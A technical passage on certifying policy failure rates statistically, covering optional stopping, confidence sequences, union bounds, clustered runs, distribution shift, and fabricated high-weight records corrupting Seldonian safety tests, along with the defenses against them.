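The earlier Clopper–Pearson plans for a failure limit of 1% were 299 runs with no failures, 473 with 1 failure or 628 with 2. A developer who recomputes the 95% bound after every run and stops when it reaches 1% in effect tries all the plans in turn. A policy that fails in just over 1% of runs then has a 9.3% chance of passing by run 628 and a 13% chance of passing by run 1,049, where the plan allows 5 failures.

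The risk keeps growing with more runs. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed number. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) proved that this affects the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's, empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson. At any small enough error level, for some value of the true probability, at least one of the intervals computed along the way is certain to miss it. They found that most earlier methods for their problem reused the full error level at every look, which invalidates those methods' proofs of correctness.

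### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that hold at all times together:

P( μ ≤ Uₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence bound holds with its stated probability only for one sample size n chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the developer can stop testing at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates agents in games with hidden information, uses a confidence sequence to stop testing as soon as the interval for an agent's average payoff is narrow enough.

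The simplest method divides the error level δ among the repeated checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality after each run n with an error level of 6δ/(π²n²), and these levels add up to δ. At 95% confidence, the half-width of the two-sided interval after 100 runs is 25.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 if the results are checked only once. After 10,000 runs, it is 3.4 points instead of 1.4.

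Betting is usually much cheaper. A gambler in a fair game could stop on reaching a wealth of 1/δ, and would still have an expected wealth of 1. The probability of ever reaching 1/δ is therefore at most δ, a result called Ville's inequality. Suppose a gambler stakes 80% of current wealth on success in every run, against a candidate failure rate of 1%. Each success multiplies the wealth by 1.0081 and each failure by 0.2, and the policy passes when the wealth reaches 20. The table shows how many runs this takes, compared with three other designs:

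| Failures so far | One planned test | Three planned looks, 1.67% error each | Bet of 80%, stop at any time | Clopper–Pearson, error spread over every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 408 | 373 | about 1,840 |
| 1 | 473 | 603 | 574 | about 2,190 |
| 2 | 628 | 773 | 775 | about 2,480 |

In every row, the betting test needs more runs than the planned test, but the developer does not have to guess the number of failures beforehand. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the betting test after about 470 runs on average. The planned test that allows 2 failures always takes 628 runs and rejects this policy 3% of the time.

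Snyder and colleagues used the same principle to compare robot policies. They report needing fewer runs than tests of fixed size, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential methods that record only success or failure.

### How fast to spend the error

Kueffner and colleagues studied Markov decision processes, models in which an agent chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. Their software is not given the transition probabilities. It samples the system to estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, and keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so it must check the estimate repeatedly as data accumulate.

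The one earlier method they considered sound halves the error share at each new look, so the shares shrink too fast. If the looks are 100 runs apart, the term ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula grows in proportion to the number of runs, which cancels the benefit of more data, and the one-sided margin never falls below 5.9 percentage points. With shares that shrink like 1/n², the margin goes to zero, roughly as √((ln n + ln(1/δ))/n). The best possible rate replaces ln n with ln ln n. After a million runs, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6.

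Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on a set of standard models, with ten repetitions each. A score of 2 means that a method needed on average twice as many samples as the best method for each model:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier sound method | 50 |
| Hoeffding, halving the error, new implementation | 22 |
| Hoeffding, slower spending | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding, slower spending, updating estimates after every sample | 3.3 |
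| New test of the expected value | 1.3 |

Their main result, a 50-fold reduction in samples, thus combines several improvements. The largest step in the table comes from changing how the method allocates the error probability and spaces its looks at the data. The new test improves on this further by directly bounding the average value of the next state, which avoids dividing the error among separate transition probabilities. On single distributions, it was sometimes more precise than a Clopper–Pearson calculation that used the whole error level at one time. However, a confidence sequence based on a betting version of Hoeffding's inequality scored 11, which is worse than simply dividing the error among the looks.

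### Many policies or constraints

The error level can be divided in the same way among several policies or several safety constraints. The probability that at least one of k bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their error levels, so giving each bound an error level of δ/k keeps this probability at or below δ. This is called the union bound, or Bonferroni correction.

When a bound's error probability falls exponentially with the number of runs, dividing δ among k bounds requires few extra runs, because ln(k/δ) = ln(1/δ) + ln k. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% when no run fails takes 299 runs for one bound, 528 for ten, 757 for a hundred and 986 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds about 229 runs. If one policy has to meet a hundred constraints, the same 757 runs can be used to test all of them, but a hundred policies need 757 runs each. By contrast, Chebyshev's inequality,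 which uses only the variance, would need a margin ten times as wide for each of a hundred bounds.

Normal approximations become much less reliable at these small error levels, because they are least accurate far out in the tail. For a policy that fails in 2% of runs and is tested 1,000 times, the Wald bound at a nominal error level of 5% is wrong 6.4% of the time, which is tolerable. At 0.05%, the level used for each of a hundred bounds, it is wrong 0.47% of the time, nine times as often as intended. If a hundred such policies are tested independently, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 37% instead of 5%.

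*AnyRank* (2026) calls the union bound inefficient for ranking several robot policies. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so splitting a 5% error level equally leaves 0.11% for each comparison. The paper instead adapts graphical procedures to tests that can stop early. These procedures pass the error share of a settled comparison to those still open. For independent bounds, however, the union bound is nearly tight. With a hundred bounds at 0.05% each, it limits the chance of at least one error to 5%, and independence lowers that limit only to 4.88%. The union bound is looser when errors tend to occur together, as they do when similar policies face the same tasks.

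Developers can also increase their chance of error without noticing. Thomas proposed plotting a policy's lower bound at every confidence level, but warned that the bounds do not all hold simultaneously. He also designed an algorithm that repeatedly replaces its policy with one that passes a new safety test. Each round has a probability of at most δ of accepting a bad policy, so the probability of accepting at least one over k rounds can reach kδ. After 20 independent rounds with an actual error rate of 5% each, that probability is 64%.

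### Runs that share a scene

Suppose a robot completes 300 runs without a failure, 15 in each of 20 scenes. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. But if the scene alone determines whether the robot succeeds, the 300 runs contain only 20 independent results, and the correct bound is 13.9%. A policy that always fails in 5% of scenes has a 36% chance of encountering none of them in 20 scenes, and treating the runs as independent would then certify a failure rate of at most 1%.

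The dependence is usually weaker. If two runs in the same group of m runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent runs. With ρ = 0.1 and 15 runs per scene, this factor is 2.4, so 300 runs estimate the mean only as precisely as 125 independent ones.

Random seeds and question templates cause the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped language-model questions in which two answers from the same group had a correlation of 0.5 at a typical setting. The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals, which treat the questions as independent, did not have the right coverage. Clustered standard errors, which add the covariance within each group to the normal formula, also failed in small samples.

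An exact solution is to average the scores within each group and treat each average as one score between 0 and 1. If the groups are independent and equally large, Gaffke's bound applies to these averages. For the robot it gives 13.9%, and additional runs in the same 20 scenes would not lower it. The developer should use more scenes with fewer runs in each.

Some other kinds of dependence are harmless for certain bounds. Zhu and Duchi arrange the conditions in order, from the strictest to the loosest:

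| Condition on the runs | Example | Exact bounds that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same distribution | a new random task for each run | all, including Anderson's |
| Independent, with the same mean | weighted records from several old policies | Gaffke, empirical Bernstein and those below |
| Mean μ given all other runs | a shared disturbance that changes the spread but not the mean | optimized betting, extended Clopper–Pearson and those below |
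| Mean μ given the earlier runs | weighted records from a policy that was still learning | betting with stakes set during the game, Hoeffding |

The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound also belongs in the last row, because runs are independent if each fails with probability μ regardless of earlier outcomes. None of these conditions holds for the shared scenes, where one failure makes the next more likely.

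*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences that allow the policy generating the records to change at every step. Dividing weighted scores by their total weight makes each score depend on all the others, so the usual inequalities no longer apply.

### Conditions after the test

Thomas gives two examples of later changes that his guarantees do not cover: wear in a robot's parts after the data are collected, and bacterial resistance to a treatment that worked well in the old records. He argues that some assumption that the future will resemble the past is unavoidable, since past data provide no information about a future that does not.

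If the developer can bound how much conditions change, they can adjust the certificate. Suppose the certified limit on the failure rate is 1% and no kind of task is more than twice as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most 2%. If instead 2% of deployed runs are of a kind absent from the test, the policy might fail in all of them, and the limit rises to about 3%. These bounds have to come from knowledge of the deployment, because the test scores contain no information about it.

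### Does a false model excuse a false normality assumption?

Thomas's defense of approximate bounds was that, with enough records, such changes may cause more error than a false assumption of normality.

His argument holds for large samples. With 100,000 runs of a policy that fails 1% of the time, the 95% Wald upper bound falls below the true failure rate about 5.3% of the time, so the normal approximation adds little error. The bound is about 0.05 percentage points above the observed rate. If the failure rate in deployment rises to 1.1%, both this bound and the Clopper–Pearson bound are too low more than 90% of the time.

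With 100 runs, by contrast, the Wald bound's false assumption of normality causes all of the error. If a policy fails in 2% of runs, its Wald bound is wrong 13% of the time, whether the failure rate stays the same after the test or rises by a tenth, to 2.2%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is never wrong in either case.

Even for large samples, the argument is not a good reason to choose an approximate bound. With 100,000 runs, Clopper–Pearson adds less than 0.002 percentage points to the Wald bound, so the guarantee barely loosens the bound. The argument does imply that, once the margin is smaller than the likely change in conditions, retesting the policy under current conditions is more useful than adding old runs.

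### Wrong ranges and wrong scores

Assuming too narrow a range for a score can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a developer assumes that a run scores at most 1, but one run in 1,000 scores 50 and the rest score 0. The true mean is 0.05. In 90% of tests with 100 runs, every observed score is 0 and the upper bound is 0.03, which is below the true mean.

Scoring mistakes bias the result in a similar way. If reviewers overlook a fifth of all failures, the bound applies to 80% of the true failure rate, so a reported bound of 1% should be 1.25%. If the developer knows only that at most 2 of 299 recorded successes could be failures, counting 2 failures keeps the guarantee and raises the bound from 1% to 2.1%.

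Corrupted records can do much more damage when runs have importance weights. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) considered an attacker who adds k fabricated runs to n genuine ones to get a bad policy approved. Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. For example, Ozisik and Thomas mention sepsis treatment records that came from doctors' handwritten notes and could contain the wrong drug or patient name.

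The attacker's best strategy is to add runs with the largest possible weight, w, and a perfect score. This can raise Hoeffding's lower bound by as much as

w · [ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) + k/(n + k) ].

The two square roots account for the larger sample's narrower margin, and the last term is the fabricated share of the data. In a direct test all weights are 1, so one fabricated run among 300 raises the bound by about 0.35 percentage points. In the earlier example with 20 choices per run, the largest weight is about a million, so one fabricated run among 10,000 raises the bound by about 105, even though the true mean can be at most 1.

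Hoeffding's bound in that example was −12,800, so an attacker would need more than a hundred fabricated runs to make it positive. Tighter methods are easier to manipulate. A single fabricated run raises Gaffke's lower bound from 0.96 to above 6. In the estimator that divides by the total weight, that run accounts for 99% of the total, so its score almost completely determines the estimate.

The dissertation *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild* (2021) likewise found that a few corrupted records can completely break the guarantees of some safe learning algorithms. It proposes a more robust algorithm, Panacea, and demonstrates it on a gridworld and a simulation of diabetes treatment. Ozisik and Thomas defend against corruption by capping the weights, and the user must supply the limit on the number of corrupted records used to set the cap. For 10,000 runs with at most 10 corrupted, a cap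 of about 99 keeps the increase in Hoeffding's bound below 0.1. The safety test must then require the policy to beat its threshold by 0.1.

Hoeffding's bound is still useless with this cap, because its margin alone is 1.2. An analyst could instead apply the cap before computing Gaffke's bound. The largest weight in the genuine sample was 62, so the cap would not change those runs, and the 10 fabricated runs could raise the average by only about 0.1. Deleting suspicious runs by hand is unsafe, because a rare genuine run can look exactly like a fabricated one.
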